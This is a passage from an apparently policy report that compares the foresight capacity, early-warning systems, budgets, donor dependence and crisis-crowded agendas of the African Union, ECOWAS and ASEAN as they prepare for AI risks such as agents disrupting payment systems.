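| How will people buy food? | Each country keeps extra cash and a way to pay offline | This costs money every year, attack or no attack |
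| When may a government publicly blame someone? | After technical teams from several members agree on the evidence | A government under pressure at home may not wait |

Leaders would have to decide all this at an ordinary summit, possibly years before any attack. Agents can do a great deal of damage in the time eleven offices need to arrange a call, so an emergency summit would come too late for the first two decisions.

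The same scenario would lead to a different list in West Africa. Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Guinea-Bissau, Senegal and Togo share a currency and a central bank with Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger, which have left ECOWAS. An ECOWAS summit therefore could not settle payment links without those three countries. An analyst working through the scenario would notice this quickly, and leaders would do better to learn it from an exercise than during an attack.

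### Long-range visions

All three organisations plan decades ahead, but planning differs from foresight. The UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA) defines strategic planning as setting out long-term visions, choosing priorities and allocating resources, and describes foresight as complementary to it. A vision describes the future that leaders want, while a foresight unit also works through futures they want to avoid and revises its scenarios as new evidence arrives.

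The African Union's Agenda 2063 is a fifty-year plan for a prosperous and united continent. The Pardee Institute (2026), a forecasting centre at the University of Denver, used a computer model to help the AU set targets for the plan's second decade and estimate their cost. This long-range analysis mainly addresses how to reach a goal. Cybersecurity is one of the Agenda's flagship projects, but that project focuses on data protection and online safety and does not cover a technological disaster affecting several countries.

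ECOWAS leaders adopted Vision 2050 in December 2021. Its five pillars cover peace and security, governance, economic integration, sustainable development and social inclusion. Technology appears mainly as a means to these ends. ECOWAS reports that its director of cabinet cited the vision at the Lagos meeting in January 2026, when he urged the organisation to use AI and related technologies to expand economic opportunities and improve services.

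ASEAN comes closest to naming AI as a danger. The Community Vision 2045 (ASEAN, 2025), which its leaders adopted in Kuala Lumpur, lists "Artificial intelligence" as one of seventeen "megatrends", without explanation. Elsewhere the vision presents technology mostly as a source of growth. In the accompanying political-security plan, members agree to cooperate against the misuse of AI, exchange information on cyber threats and coordinate their positions on autonomous weapons. They also agree to promote studies by universities and think tanks to identify new cross-border dangers. Those studies could provide some horizon scanning, but occasional academic research can't replace a team assigned to do it continuously.

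### The African Union's Continental Early Warning System

Africa's regional organisations have teams that monitor continuously for threats, mostly signs of war. African leaders agreed in 2002 to set up the Continental Early Warning System, after the genocide in Rwanda had shown the harm of acting late. Its staff were to collect and analyse information and recommend a course of action to the head of the AU Commission and the Peace and Security Council.

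*The African Union's Early Warning System* (Engel 2022) describes how the system worked. Engel has advised the AU's peace and security department since 2006, so he knows the system first-hand and may also be attached to it. The analysts used only open sources. One program archived thousands of online news reports every ten minutes, another displayed live news on a map, and a third estimated how vulnerable each country was to conflict. The analysts used this material to write best-case, worst-case and no-change scenarios for a country.

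In 2013 the African Union's Peace and Security Council decided to use horizon scanning to review threats at least every six months, which would have meant about nineteen reviews by the time Engel published. He found two meetings explicitly devoted to horizon scanning, in May 2016 and December 2019, although the early-warning system's staff also briefed the Council on other occasions. By 2022 the staff had stopped writing scenarios because they were short of time and people.

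Then the AU lost the unit, possibly by accident, when it merged two departments in 2021. A consultancy drew the new organisation chart and left the warning system out. The system's functions passed to three regional desks of five analysts each, who spent most of their time on current conflicts. In November 2025 the AU held a four-day review in Kigali aimed at "re-engineering" the system, according to Bebington in *ACCORD attends AU CEWS Strategic Assessment and Review Meeting*.

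AI was already on the system's agenda before the reorganisation. Engel lists the relation between AI and violent conflict among the system's newer themes, along with climate change and pandemics. An analyst working on that theme might study how fake videos inflame tensions during an election. An attack on banks by runaway AI agents would fall outside the theme unless someone expected it to lead to violence.

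### ECOWAS's network of field monitors

The ECOWAS Early Warning and Response Network (ECOWARN) relies more on people. Haken, Taft Nasri and Reece (2024), in *Linking Early Warning and Early Response Networks in West Africa*, counted 77 field monitors, with seven in Nigeria and five in each other country. Many are university students or lecturers, who receive a monthly stipend. They send weekly reports to Abuja, where analysts turn them into monthly reports, alerts and recommendations. The network probably lost fifteen monitors when Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger, where violence was among the worst in the region, left ECOWAS.

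The monitors' reports feed 56 indicators under five themes: crime, terrorism and security, public health, governance and human rights, and the environment. Technology is not among them, so ECOWAS's Early Warning Directorate does not yet monitor AI as a danger. But at a workshop in Dakar in October 2025, the directorate introduced AI tools to help its analysts detect patterns in crime, according to TechAfrica News' *ECOWAS Integrates Artificial Intelligence to Strengthen Crime Analysis and Regional Security* (2025).

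The network is still operating. Its field monitors met in Lomé in February 2026 to review how they collect data (ECOWAS, 2026). It has partners in each member state, where governments have set up or are setting up national centres to pass warnings to the relevant ministries.

### Foresight for growth, food and science

The AU's development agency, AUDA-NEPAD, has an Economic Analysis and Foresight Unit. In a speech about the unit's work, Gopaul, who leads its think-tank programme, mentioned papers on Africa's place in the G20 and on how trade affects children, and help with the second ten-year plan for Agenda 2063. The Pardee Institute has trained the agency's staff to use its model, and earlier joint reports covered hunger, free trade and the long-term effects of COVID-19. The people who carried out these projects know how to build scenarios, though none of the projects was about dangerous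 technology.

The AU Commission has gone further with foresight on food. In Nairobi in December 2025 it began drafting a continental framework for foresight and an AU charter to make the practice permanent. The African Union reports that the World Bank supported the meeting and that a yearly forum was to follow from 2026. The commissioner for agriculture called for foresight throughout the AU, the regional economic communities and national governments. Officials could use the charter to justify work on AI if it keeps that wide scope, but they will need a separate decision if it covers only farming.

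ASEAN has run two related exercises for its next science plan. In one, 80 people from all the member states attended workshops in Jakarta and online, where they ranked ten forces of change by their likely impact over the coming decade (ASEAN, 2025). They ranked the environment first, followed by politics and governance, and then food and water (ASEAN, 2025). Technology was not in the top three for impact or for uncertainty. The participants' priorities for action began with skills and talent.

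The other exercise produced *ASEAN Ahead*, which Malaysia's foreign minister launched in October 2025. Academy of Sciences Malaysia's *Advancing Foresight in ASEAN for a Postnormal World* (2025) reports that researchers from ten countries developed four scenarios for the region. The preferred one is called "Collective Prosperity". *ASEAN Ahead* describes science and technology as "engines" of growth. ASEAN's ministers endorsed the study as the basis of the science plan, so it has a clear route into policy, which many foresight reports lack. But it was a single project, and there is no public sign that the ASEAN Secretariat has a standing foresight team to update the scenarios. Rushdi, who heads a Malaysian technology foresight body, argues that ASEAN must now turn foresight into "funding, frameworks and measurable outcomes".

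### The gap between warning and response

Africa's conflict early-warning systems have struggled for years to turn warnings into action. An evaluation of ECOWARN after ten years of operation found a significant gap between alert and response, as ECOWAS (2022) acknowledges. Gnanguênon (2021), in *Pivoting to African Conflict Prevention*, found that the AU and ECOWAS had improved their technical cooperation but that the gap persisted, partly because warning officials lacked resources and had no regular contact with decision-makers.

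Haken and colleagues carried out the widest of these studies, combining data from eight warning systems in West Africa with a survey of people working in peace and development and 55 interviews. They found that such systems fail in three ways: the data have gaps, such as missing reports from remote areas; information gets stuck on its way up a hierarchy; and the recipients may lack the money or political will to respond. Haken and colleagues recommend connecting the systems, so that a local mediator or civil society group can act when a ministry does not. Their organisation, the Fund for Peace, had worked with ECOWAS on early warning, so the study is not an outside audit.

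The AU, ECOWAS and their East African counterpart send their confidential reports mainly to senior politicians, according to *High Expectations*, a study published by the South African Institute of International Affairs. This secrecy makes warnings easier to ignore, because journalists and members of parliament cannot question a president about a report they don't know exists.

Graphic Online's opinion piece *Africa's atrocity prevention gap* argues that people predicted every major atrocity in Africa over the past decade, and says warnings were ignored in places including Sudan, Ethiopia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The argument has force, but it considers only atrocities that happened, leaving out false warnings and any that led a mediator to calm a dispute before it made the news. Without those cases, nobody can calculate how often warnings work.

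Ghana offers a closer parallel to long-term technology risk because there was no emergency. In 2017 it became the first country to volunteer for an AU assessment of the deeper causes of conflict. The report, finished in 2018, pointed to youth unemployment, corruption and a lack of accountability. The process was also meant to produce a detailed plan for addressing these problems, but according to Engel nobody drafted one. Many of the remedies, such as investment in schools and jobs, were also far beyond the AU's means.

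ECOWAS has tried to narrow the gap by bringing analysts and responders together. ECOWAS (2022) reports that its Early Warning Directorate, with American support, held the first meeting of a joint working group on analysis and response planning in August 2022. For the payments scenario, such a group would need central bankers and computer security officials, who have had little reason to attend meetings about armed conflict.

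AI warnings are also harder to support with evidence than conflict warnings, because conflict analysts can compare the present with a long record. Haken and colleagues found, for example, that deaths in violence linked to herding tend to rise in the drier months. There is no comparable record of AI agents attacking several countries at once, so an analyst would have to persuade ministers with test results and a plausible scenario. Scenarios are therefore more useful for AI than for conflict, but also easier to dismiss.

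### The European Commission's foresight work

The European Commission has taken foresight further than any of the three organisations. It has a foresight centre within its in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, and has published strategic foresight reports since 2020. A 2021 reform also gave foresight a place in lawmaking. Officials are supposed to use it in impact assessments, the studies of likely effects that accompany major proposals (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2025). *Foresight for Better Regulation in the European Commission* (Stoermer, 2022) describes one use, which is to stress-test a policy. Officials ask whether the policy would still work if, say, energy prices doubled or trade with a major partner collapsed.

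Practice has lagged behind the rule. According to European Sources Online, a European Parliament briefing found that dedicated foresight studies supported nine of the 63 impact assessments it examined. The share of assessments with some element of foresight had grown, but quality varied greatly between departments. The briefing also noted that foresight studies take time and resources, even for an institution with its own research service.

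There is even less evidence that foresight changed decisions. The European Commission says foresight is embedded in its policymaking, but that is its own assessment, and a study attached to a proposal may not have changed it. The Critical Raw Materials Act, which the Commission proposed in 2023, is a more persuasive case. The Joint Research Centre supported it with projections of how much lithium, rare earths and other materials Europe would need for batteries, wind turbines and similar technologies. But Russia's invasion of Ukraine had just shown European governments the danger of depending on one supplier, so the forecasts probably shaped the details of the law more than the decision to have one.

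Europe's foresight is not mainly about catastrophic AI either. CADE's *The EU's 2025 Strategic Foresight Report* highlights frontier AI in its headline, but its summary presents digital technologies largely as foundations of resilience, competitiveness and security.

The link to lawmaking is the part most worth copying, and copying it does not require a research centre. An ASEAN or ECOWAS official who sends ministers a draft on digital payments could attach one page showing how it would hold up in two scenarios. If the draft connected more banks without giving anyone the power to disconnect them, ministers would see the problem before approving the draft.

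### Is foresight a luxury?

An official in Addis Ababa could fairly object that the AU has wars to deal with now. Analysts assigned to write about AI agents in 2030 are unavailable to work on Sudan. Poor organisations also have many unmet needs that they can identify without scenarios, and even a good report about the future is not much use to a ministry that cannot pay its computer security staff.

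Supporters of foresight reply that it is cheap, since the main cost is a few salaries, and can build on existing systems. ECOWARN has a situation room, a monthly reporting cycle and national partners. ECOWAS could add technology as a sixth theme and hire one analyst to cover it. The AU could do the same as it rebuilds its own system. It could instead use the framework in the African Union Commission's *Africa's Institutional Framework for Multi-Hazard Early Warning and Early Action System* (2023), which covers warnings about natural and other hazards.

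They are right about the money, but the AU's experience shows a weakness in the plan. Its conflict analysts were already trained and instructed to write scenarios, but they stopped because crises took up their time. An analyst covering AI alongside them would face the same pressure whenever a coup took place. The post would need written protection, such as a rule that its holder does not join crisis teams, and a fixed place on the agenda of a ministerial meeting twice a year.

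The existing field monitors could not track AI just by adding it to their weekly forms. A lecturer in Kumasi may hear early about a land dispute, but cannot see that an AI agent at a local bank has begun to exceed its instructions. The new analyst would need to draw on published tests from safety institutes, national computer emergency teams and, above all, central banks. The analyst could start by asking each central bank how many banks let an AI agent move money without a person's approval, how many of them use the same supplier, and how long they could operate if they had to switch the agent off.

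## Budgets, staff and donors

Governing AI requires budgeted staff posts, such as an analyst to question central banks about AI agents. The African Union, ECOWAS and ASEAN have very different amounts to spend, and they get their money in different ways.

| | African Union, 2026 | ECOWAS, 2026 | ASEAN Secretariat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | US$796.0 million | 411.7 million units of account (about US$545 million) | Core budget of roughly US$20 million in the late 2010s |
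| Operations | US$169.7 million | 346.7 million units for institutions, including their programmes | Most of the core budget |
| Programmes | US$297.0 million | 31.3 million units for special programmes | Mostly outside the core budget |
| Peace support | US$225.7 million | 19.7 million units | None |
| Other | US$103.7 million passed on to other bodies or received as help in kind | 14.0 million units in fixed obligations | – |
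| Planned share from outside donors | About two-thirds | 23 percent | None of the core budget, but many projects |

The AU figures come from the African Union's *Decisions* (2025), which the Executive Council adopted in Malabo in July 2025. ECOWAS budgets in its own unit of account (ECOWAS 2026), worth about US$1.32 at the rate implied by APA News' *ECOWAS Parliament adopts 26m budget for 2026*. ASEAN does not publish a comparably detailed budget decision, so its figure is older and less certain.

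Salaries take up US$136.5 million of the AU's budget, or four-fifths of its operating spending. If a post costs US$150,000 on average, that would pay for about 900 people across all AU bodies. The ASEAN Secretariat employs a few hundred people. ECOWAS's budget summary does not include a headcount.

Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, who heads the AU Commission, told a meeting in June 2026 that the AU had only 30 percent of the staff it required and about a quarter of the money it needed, Channel Africa reported. He was asking governments for more, and how much the AU needs depends on how much one thinks it should do. But even approved posts are slow to fill. The AU joined the G20 group of large economies in 2023, and in July 2025 ministers were still urging the Commission to recruit for the two posts they had approved in its G20 unit. In February 2026 they decided that the AU would fill vacancies gradually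 and only when it had the money, according to the African Union's *Decisions* (2026).

### The African Union's contributions and import levy

Each AU member must pay an assessed contribution every year, based mainly on the size of its economy. These contributions came to US$200 million for 2026. They cover nearly all the AU's operations but only an eighth of its programmes.

In Johannesburg in 2015, African Union leaders set targets for the share of the Union's budget that African countries should fund themselves. They planned to meet them over five years from 2016, but the Union still relies on outside funding.

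| Part of the AU budget | Target for African funding | 2026 budget |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 100% | 100% |
| Programmes | 75% | 22.6% |
| Peace support | 25% | 6.6% |

The figure for programmes includes money from African banks and the AU's own income. Xinhua's *AU leaders call for self-reliance in financing Africa's development priorities* (2026) reports a less favourable figure from Youssouf, who said on 4 December 2026 that international partners finance about 81 percent of the programme budget. The two figures roughly agree if one includes the money that the AU only passes on to other bodies.

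To meet the targets, leaders agreed in Kigali in 2016 on a 0.2 percent levy on eligible imports from outside Africa. Customs officers would collect US$200 on a US$100,000 shipment of phones, for example, and the government would pay its AU contribution from the proceeds. The AU would no longer have to wait for finance ministries to find the money each year.

Nine years later, only 17 of the 55 members were applying the levy, as Youssouf complained in the African Union's *AUC Chairperson expressed gratitude to President Teodoro Obiang Nguema Mbasogo* (2025). Some governments had worried that it would break world trade rules, and finance ministries tend to dislike taxes whose revenue they cannot redirect.

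The AU has less of a problem with late payment than its reputation suggests. Members had paid 73 percent of their 2025 contributions by the end of June that year, but the Executive Council still imposed sanctions on 16 states for arrears. Penalties range from losing the right to speak at meetings to being excluded from them, so they work only on governments that want to attend. The AU had already suspended the four states under the heavier sanctions, Burkina Faso, Guinea, Mali and Niger, after coups.

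Libya cleared its debt to the AU after the AU offered to cancel half of it, and the AU wrote off US$28.4 million. Other debtors may have concluded that delaying payment can reduce what they owe.

A more important limit is members' own cap on their total contributions, which they set at US$200 million for 2025 and kept for 2026. They cited economic difficulties and "historically low budget performance", meaning that AU bodies often fail to spend what they are given. In 2016, according to the African Union, members' contributions came to US$169.8 million. The increase since then is smaller than US inflation, so in real terms members now owe the AU less than they did when they promised to make it self-reliant.

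Individual governments may still pay more. Ncube (2026), in *Ethiopia Doubles Its African Union Bill Just as Washington Steps Back*, reports that Ethiopia's contribution will rise to about US$15 million from 2027 as it enters the top tier of payers. But if the cap stays, a larger Ethiopian share mostly reduces what other members owe.

Foreign and finance ministers met in Accra in November 2026 to try again. Kenya backed a plan called Option C, which includes the same 0.2 percent levy, according to allAfrica's *Mudavadi, Mbadi Back Increased African Funding to Reduce AU's Reliance On Donors* (2026). Heads of state are due to consider the meeting's recommendations at their summit on 30 and 31 January 2027. Their decision will probably come too late for next year's budget, for which Youssouf has already promised austerity.

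### ECOWAS's community levy

ECOWAS has the kind of compulsory import levy that the AU has been trying to create. Its members charge a community levy of 0.5 percent on goods from outside the region, which comes to US$500 on a US$100,000 shipment. Revenue grows with trade, and member states don't have to negotiate each country's share at a summit.

Much of the levy money does not reach ECOWAS. It budgeted for 187.8 million units from the levy in 2024 and recorded receipts of 87.0 million, or 46 percent. By the end of October 2025 it had received 79.9 million, about half of what it expected by that date. Figures for earlier years are less reliable, since the budget table gives the same receipts for 2022 and 2023. National customs services collect the levy, so a government short of cash can hold on to it. ECOWAS has also lost the levies of the three members that left.

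ECOWAS responded by budgeting for 6 percent more levy income in 2026. It also expects to collect 54.6 million units in old arrears, although it recovered only 11.9 million in 2024 and 37.7 million in the first ten months of 2025. It plans to draw another 64.8 million from bank balances left over from earlier years. An ECOWAS programme can therefore have an approved budget but no cash. In 2024 ECOWAS approved 397.2 million units of spending and spent 172.7 million.

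At a review of the Commission's work in 2026, its outgoing management described repeated efforts to persuade governments to pay their arrears, according to ECOWAS. A new foresight team would be among the easiest things to postpone while the Commission waited for the money, because nobody would yet depend on the team's work.

### Equal shares in ASEAN

ASEAN's Charter requires members to pay equal annual contributions to the secretariat's operating budget, so Laos pays the same as Singapore, whose economy is more than thirty times the size. In the late 2010s, each of the ten members paid roughly US$2 million towards a core budget of about US$20 million.

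Equal payment suits an organisation that decides by consensus, because no member can claim a larger say for having paid more. It also limits the budget to what the poorest or least willing member will accept. Singapore could add US$1 million to the core budget only if each of the other ten members did the same.

ASEAN gets around the rule by paying for much of its work outside the core budget. Members and dialogue partners (outside states and blocs with a formal standing relationship to ASEAN) can make voluntary contributions to particular projects. The digital ministers also have the ASEAN Digital Fund for joint projects. Such a fund is better suited to a study or training course than to an analyst's salary, which has to be paid every year. ASEAN does not appear to have published how much of the fund goes to AI safety.

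The secretariat of ASEAN AI Safe will need permanent funding, but its source is still undecided. Malaysia could pay as host, which would be quick but would leave the network vulnerable to a change of government there. Equal contributions would give every member a stake but require all eleven to agree. Foreign governments or AI companies could also pay, but this would make the network somewhat less independent.

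### What the organisations spend on AI

None of the three organisations has published a total for its spending on AI. The AU's Continental AI Strategy gives no figure for the cost of carrying it out, so ministers cannot tell what share of it they have funded. The AU's 2026 budget has no separate line for AI, and the money is spread across the general budgets of the Commission, the development agency AUDA-NEPAD and other bodies.

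The AU's science offices are small. The African Observatory of Science, Technology and Innovation, which collects statistics on research across the continent, has US$408,738 for 2026. Almost all of that is for salaries, leaving US$26,348 for programmes. The African Scientific Research and Innovation Council has US$272,908. Their combined budgets are about a third of what a modest foresight unit would cost.

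ECOWAS's special programmes once included one on youth entrepreneurship in information technology. It had a budget of about 544,000 units in 2023, but ECOWAS spent none of it, and the programme has had no money since. APA News reports that the ECOWAS Parliament's 2026 budget is partly meant to carry out the conclusions of a seminar on AI, but does not say how much money this will take.

The Africa AI Fund announced in Kigali has a target of US$60 billion, about 75 times the AU's whole budget for 2026, or 300 years of members' contributions at the present cap. It is meant to combine public, private and charitable money, mostly for things like computing, skills and companies. As of December 2026, there is no public total of commitments to the fund. Governments and investors may be spending heavily on African data centres, but that would not show that the fund is more than a target.

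Even a successful fund might do little for safety. Investors finance data centres because they expect a return, but a team that warns governments about AI agents has nothing to sell, so the fund's founders would have to reserve a share for such work. Even 0.01% of the fund would be US$6 million.

### The price of a foresight unit

A hypothetical unit with eight staff would cost US$1.2 million a year to staff if each person cost US$150,000, including benefits and office space. Another US$800,000 for research, travel, exercises and meetings would bring the annual total to US$2 million. If ASEAN's eleven members shared that equally, each would pay about US$182,000 a year.

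| | African Union | ECOWAS | ASEAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per member, shared equally | US$36,000 | US$167,000 | US$182,000 |
| Share of the budget | 0.25% | 0.4% | About 10% of the older core budget |
| A comparable sum | US$2.1 million approved for renovating Africa House, an AU building | About US$2.1 million to move to a new version of its accounting software | One member's yearly contribution |

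ECOWAS clearly considers sums of this size affordable for its accounts department. The AU raised US$2.6 million towards Africa House from Afreximbank, an African trade bank. Both costs are mainly temporary, but analysts have to be paid every year.

Comparing the unit's cost with US$796 million can mislead, because most of that money is earmarked. The Commission has only US$11.2 million of members' contributions for all its programmes. The unit's research and meetings would take 7 percent of that, so another department would lose a project it had counted on. The eight salaries would be easier to absorb, at under 2 percent of the Commission's staff costs, but they would compete for money with posts the AU has already left vacant.

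Still, the AU finds money quickly when leaders have chosen a subject. Its theme for 2025 was reparations for Africans and people of African descent. That July the Executive Council approved the terms for two expert groups on reparations. It told the Commission to convene them using money from that year's budget adjustment, which included about US$299,000 for the theme. The same sum would pay two foresight analysts for a year. Members also give extra to causes they favour, as Algeria did in 2025 with US$1 million for the AU's governance review body.

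The AU is limited more by its priorities than by money. ECOWAS is also short of cash, but the levy revenue that governments had failed to pass on by October 2025 would have funded the unit for nearly fifty years. In ASEAN, the obstacle is the contribution rule. Even Timor-Leste, with a state budget of around US$2 billion, could afford US$182,000, but increasing the core budget by a tenth for one new team would be hard to defend to colleagues who have waited years for a small increase. A voluntary fund would avoid that argument.

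The current reforms could make it harder for foresight work to win priority. In Accra, Kenya's prime cabinet secretary, Musalia Mudavadi, argued that the AU should concentrate on programmes with "measurable benefits to African citizens". Organisers can count the people reached by a vaccination campaign, but a foresight unit would have trouble proving that its advice had prevented a banking crisis. Its supporters would therefore need to promise things that ministers can check, such as two exercises a year and a written answer from every central bank.

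### Depending on donors

Outside donors could fund such a unit quickly. US$2 million is a small grant for a large foundation or a rich country's foreign ministry, and one official can often approve it without waiting for the AU's 55 member governments. The World Bank's support for the AU's work on food foresight shows that donors will fund this kind of activity.

Donors can also be more reliable than members. By October 2025 ECOWAS had received 84 percent of the external funding it expected by then, compared with 52 percent of the levy. Donors were due to supply 23 percent of its income that year but had supplied a third of what had arrived. But in 2023 ECOWAS budgeted for 128.4 million units from outside and recorded only 6.4 million.

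One argument against relying on donors is that they can influence which work gets done. An AU team funded by a European government might study whatever that government worries about, such as disinformation, and leave dependence on foreign cloud companies for later. This can happen without donors insisting on it, because staff who want a grant renewed can guess what the donor would like. AU ministers have already complained of a more direct problem, which is that priorities shift after programmes have begun. In February 2026 they asked AU bodies to prevent this by putting stronger accountability clauses into agreements with partners. They also asked for a full list of staff paid with external and non-African money, and for an account of what the Commission was doing about it.

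AUDA-NEPAD is the most relevant example because it has worked on both AI and foresight. International partners supply US$68.8 million of its US$93.5 million budget, and members contribute US$16.2 million. The agency passes almost half of the budget on to others. Its interest in AI as a source of growth may not come from its donors, since African governments also want growth. But if it proposed a critical study of a donor's technology companies, it would risk losing much more funding than the study would cost.

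Donors can also leave. The United States closed USAID, its main aid agency, in July 2025, and Britain has been cutting its aid budget. The AU has felt the effects most clearly in Somalia, where partners were to provide US$185.2 million of its peace mission's US$190.2 million budget for 2026. Zawya's *EU restores Somalia mission funding with 87mln package* (2026) reports that the European Union approved €75 million for the mission in April after paying nothing towards it for two years. A few months later, the United States decided to end critical logistical funding, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia Says It Will Continue Supporting AU Efforts in Somalia* (2026).

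By November the AU was planning a smaller force. The Rio Times' *African Union Backs Phased Somalia Pullout* (2026) reports that the AU backed two of the three phases of a plan to shrink the mission, and warned that a withdrawal driven by funding could help the armed group Al-Shabaab. Donors who can withdraw from a mission that is fighting an insurgency could more easily stop funding eight analysts writing about 2035. The unit would then lose its contacts in central banks and safety institutes along with its staff.

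Members could reduce this risk by paying the salaries and leaving other expenses to donors. In the example, ASEAN's eleven governments would contribute about US$109,000 each for the eight staff, and outside money would cover the US$800,000 for research and meetings. If a donor withdrew, the organisation would have to cancel some exercises but could keep its analysts. The AU could do the same for about US$22,000 per member. Any grant agreement should also require a year's notice before the money stops, because a regional organisation needs roughly that long to include replacement funding in its next budget.

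## Competition from wars, coups and other urgent crises

Even a foresight unit with a secure budget would need ministers to make time for its findings. In 2025 and 2026 ministers were dealing with wars in Sudan and eastern Congo, coups in West Africa and fighting between two ASEAN members.

### How a subject reaches a summit

The chair has the most influence over an ASEAN summit. The Philippines held the post in 2026, and *Speech by President Ferdinand R. Marcos Jr. at the National Launch* sets out its three priorities: peace and security, prosperity, and empowering people. Marcos put AI under peace and security, as a technology that could help ASEAN anticipate security problems.

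By May, when leaders met in Cebu, AI had mostly moved to the economic programme. The chair's main AI item, the declaration on small businesses, was one of 19 economic projects planned for that year. The Philippines also proposed an AI hub for small businesses and a September conference to hear from companies. Sarabia (2026), in *Marcos hails Philippines' ASEAN chairship, highlights over 100 outcomes*, reports how the president presented the year near its end. Because a government holds the chair for only twelve months, it has good reason to choose projects it can finish and count.

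A member can also get a subject onto the agenda without holding the chair. Togo wanted the African Union to stop using the Mercator map, which makes Africa look smaller than it is. In February 2026 leaders adopted a different projection, urged members to revise their school curricula and agreed that a champion should promote the change. The issue was not urgent, but Togo's request was specific and required little of other governments. No AU member appears to have done the same for the dangers of frontier AI.

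An emergency can reach leaders' agendas without a member state to sponsor it. Israel and the United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and ASEAN leaders adopted a joint response ten weeks later, on 8 May, because the war threatened their supplies of energy and food. The leaders' declaration on ASEAN's AI safety network came nine months after digital ministers endorsed the network.

The last constraint is time at summits. According to the African Union's *Decisions, Declarations and Resolutions* (2026), leaders decided in February to limit their summits to a day and a half and three strategic subjects, with at most two items on each. One version of the list is peace and security (with political affairs), economic integration, and Africa's voice in the world. Technical matters go to ministers and ambassadors. Leaders had already made a similar rule by 2017 and repeated it at a session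 that adopted 41 decisions, so they may not keep to it this time either.

If they do, a warning about AI would have to fit under one of those headings and arrive early. The AU's specialised ministerial committees must now finish their meetings by 31 October, to give ambassadors time to prepare the next summit. A warning that first emerged in November 2026 could miss the January 2027 summit and not be discussed until 2028, unless leaders treated it as urgent.

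The AU's theme for 2027 gives AI a chance to be raised at the summit. The theme combines a single African market for air transport with "new technologies for continental integration". Leaders who champion a cause are now normally allowed to report to the summit only if the cause is linked to the year's theme, and Abiy Ahmed, the AU's champion for AI, could reasonably claim that AI is.

### Why institutions put off slow risks

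Political scientists have found that governments have weak incentives to prevent disasters. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared American disaster spending with election results. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness, although each dollar of preparedness prevented an estimated US$15 of later damage.

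Other news can also draw attention away from a problem. Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, studied about 5,000 natural disasters around the world. The United States was less likely to send help when a disaster coincided with a big news event such as the Olympic Games. A disaster during the Games had to cause about three times as many casualties as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of American relief. Since the Games have no bearing on how much help victims need, this is strong evidence that attention is scarce.

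Public concern may be less limited than news coverage. The "finite pool of worry" theory holds that a new fear displaces an old one. Evensen and colleagues (2021) tested this by surveying people in Britain before and during the COVID-19 pandemic, and found little sign that the pandemic had reduced concern about climate change.

All this research concerns rich democracies, and regional summits work differently. Voters do not elect the AU Assembly, and some of its members took power by force. But presidents still get more credit for ending a war than for preventing something that never happened, and their time at a summit is limited.

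### The crises of 2025 and 2026

The AU had several wars to deal with at once. The war in Sudan, which began in April 2023, has driven more than ten million people from their homes. In eastern Congo, the rebel group M23 captured the cities of Goma and Bukavu in early 2025. According to Amani Africa's *Fact Sheet on the February 2026 African Union Summit* (2026), leaders were expected to pay particular attention to these two conflicts, the Sahel and South Sudan. Leaders agreed to hold a special summit on conflict prevention in Angola later in the year. Mpox, a viral disease, was a continental health emergency from August 2024 until January 2026.

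Meanwhile, African Union leaders postponed two routine meetings in the *Decision on the Postponement of the 49th Ordinary Session* (2026). At the first, due in Egypt in June 2026, foreign ministers were to settle how much each member would pay into the AU budget from 2027 to 2029. The second was the yearly meeting with the regional economic communities.

Coups threatened ECOWAS itself. Soldiers took power in Mali in 2020, Guinea in 2021, Burkina Faso in 2022 and Niger in July 2023. ECOWAS reacted most strongly to the coup in Niger. It closed borders, froze the country's assets and gave the new rulers a week to restore the elected president or face possible military action, but it sent no troops when the deadline passed. In January 2024 Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger announced that they were leaving immediately, but the ECOWAS treaty requires a year's notice, so their membership ended on 29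 January 2025.

ECOWAS lost more than half its land area, roughly a tenth of its economy and some of its levy income. The three states formed the Alliance of Sahel States, which soon introduced a 0.5 percent levy on goods from ECOWAS countries, the same rate ECOWAS charges on goods from non-members.

ECOWAS has also lost authority, which is harder to measure. Military rulers have seen that it may not carry out a threat, and that leaving does less harm than they might have feared, since ECOWAS kept trade and free movement open for the time being to the three states that left. A government is unlikely to leave over an AI reporting rule, but ECOWAS officials who are trying to win back those three states and keep the other twelve have reason to avoid any new obligation that a president might resent.

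ECOWAS can still act quickly when it has a willing government to support. When soldiers attempted a coup in Benin on 7 December 2025, Nigeria sent aircraft against them, ECOWAS ordered its standby force to Benin the same day, and the government survived. Soldiers had seized power in Guinea-Bissau the month before. On 9 December Omar Touray, then head of the ECOWAS Commission, said the region was in a state of emergency.

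Border clashes between Thailand and Cambodia, both ASEAN members, killed dozens of people and displaced hundreds of thousands in July 2025. The two governments agreed on a ceasefire that month and signed a further declaration in October. Heavy fighting resumed in December, and they reached another truce on 27 December. ASEAN observers now monitor this truce.

Myanmar's civil war, which followed a coup in 2021, has occupied ASEAN for longer. In Cebu, leaders acknowledged "minimal progress" on the peace plan they had agreed five years earlier. Ma. Theresa Lazaro, the chair's envoy to Myanmar in 2026, was trying to mediate in the war while also serving as Philippine foreign secretary, which made her responsible for much of ASEAN's diplomacy that year.

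Leaders have also had to deal with scam centres, which are guarded compounds in countries such as Myanmar and Cambodia where criminals defraud people online, often using trafficked workers. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that victims in East and Southeast Asia lost between US$18 billion and US$37 billion to scams in 2023. According to Xinhua, the main topics of the November 2026 summit included transnational crime, energy, food and smoke haze from forest fires.

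### Counting paragraphs

A simple count across two texts from 2026 gives a rough idea of AI's place among these subjects. The chair's statement from ASEAN's May summit has 185 numbered paragraphs, and the first 33 of the 41 decisions that the AU Assembly adopted in February have 439.

A numbered paragraph counts once if it contains "artificial intelligence" or "AI". It counts as "tool" if it presents AI as something to use or promote, as "risk" if it presents AI as a danger or challenge, and otherwise as "neutral". For ASEAN, the conflict figure covers paragraphs about a particular war or territorial dispute. The AU text discusses conflict more generally, so its figure covers every paragraph in a decision or under a heading about peace, security or conflict. The two conflict figures are therefore not comparable.

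| | ASEAN, May 2026 | African Union, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs counted | 185 | 439 |
| Mention AI | 11 | 10 |
| – as a tool | 8 | 8 |
| – as a risk | 2 | 0 |
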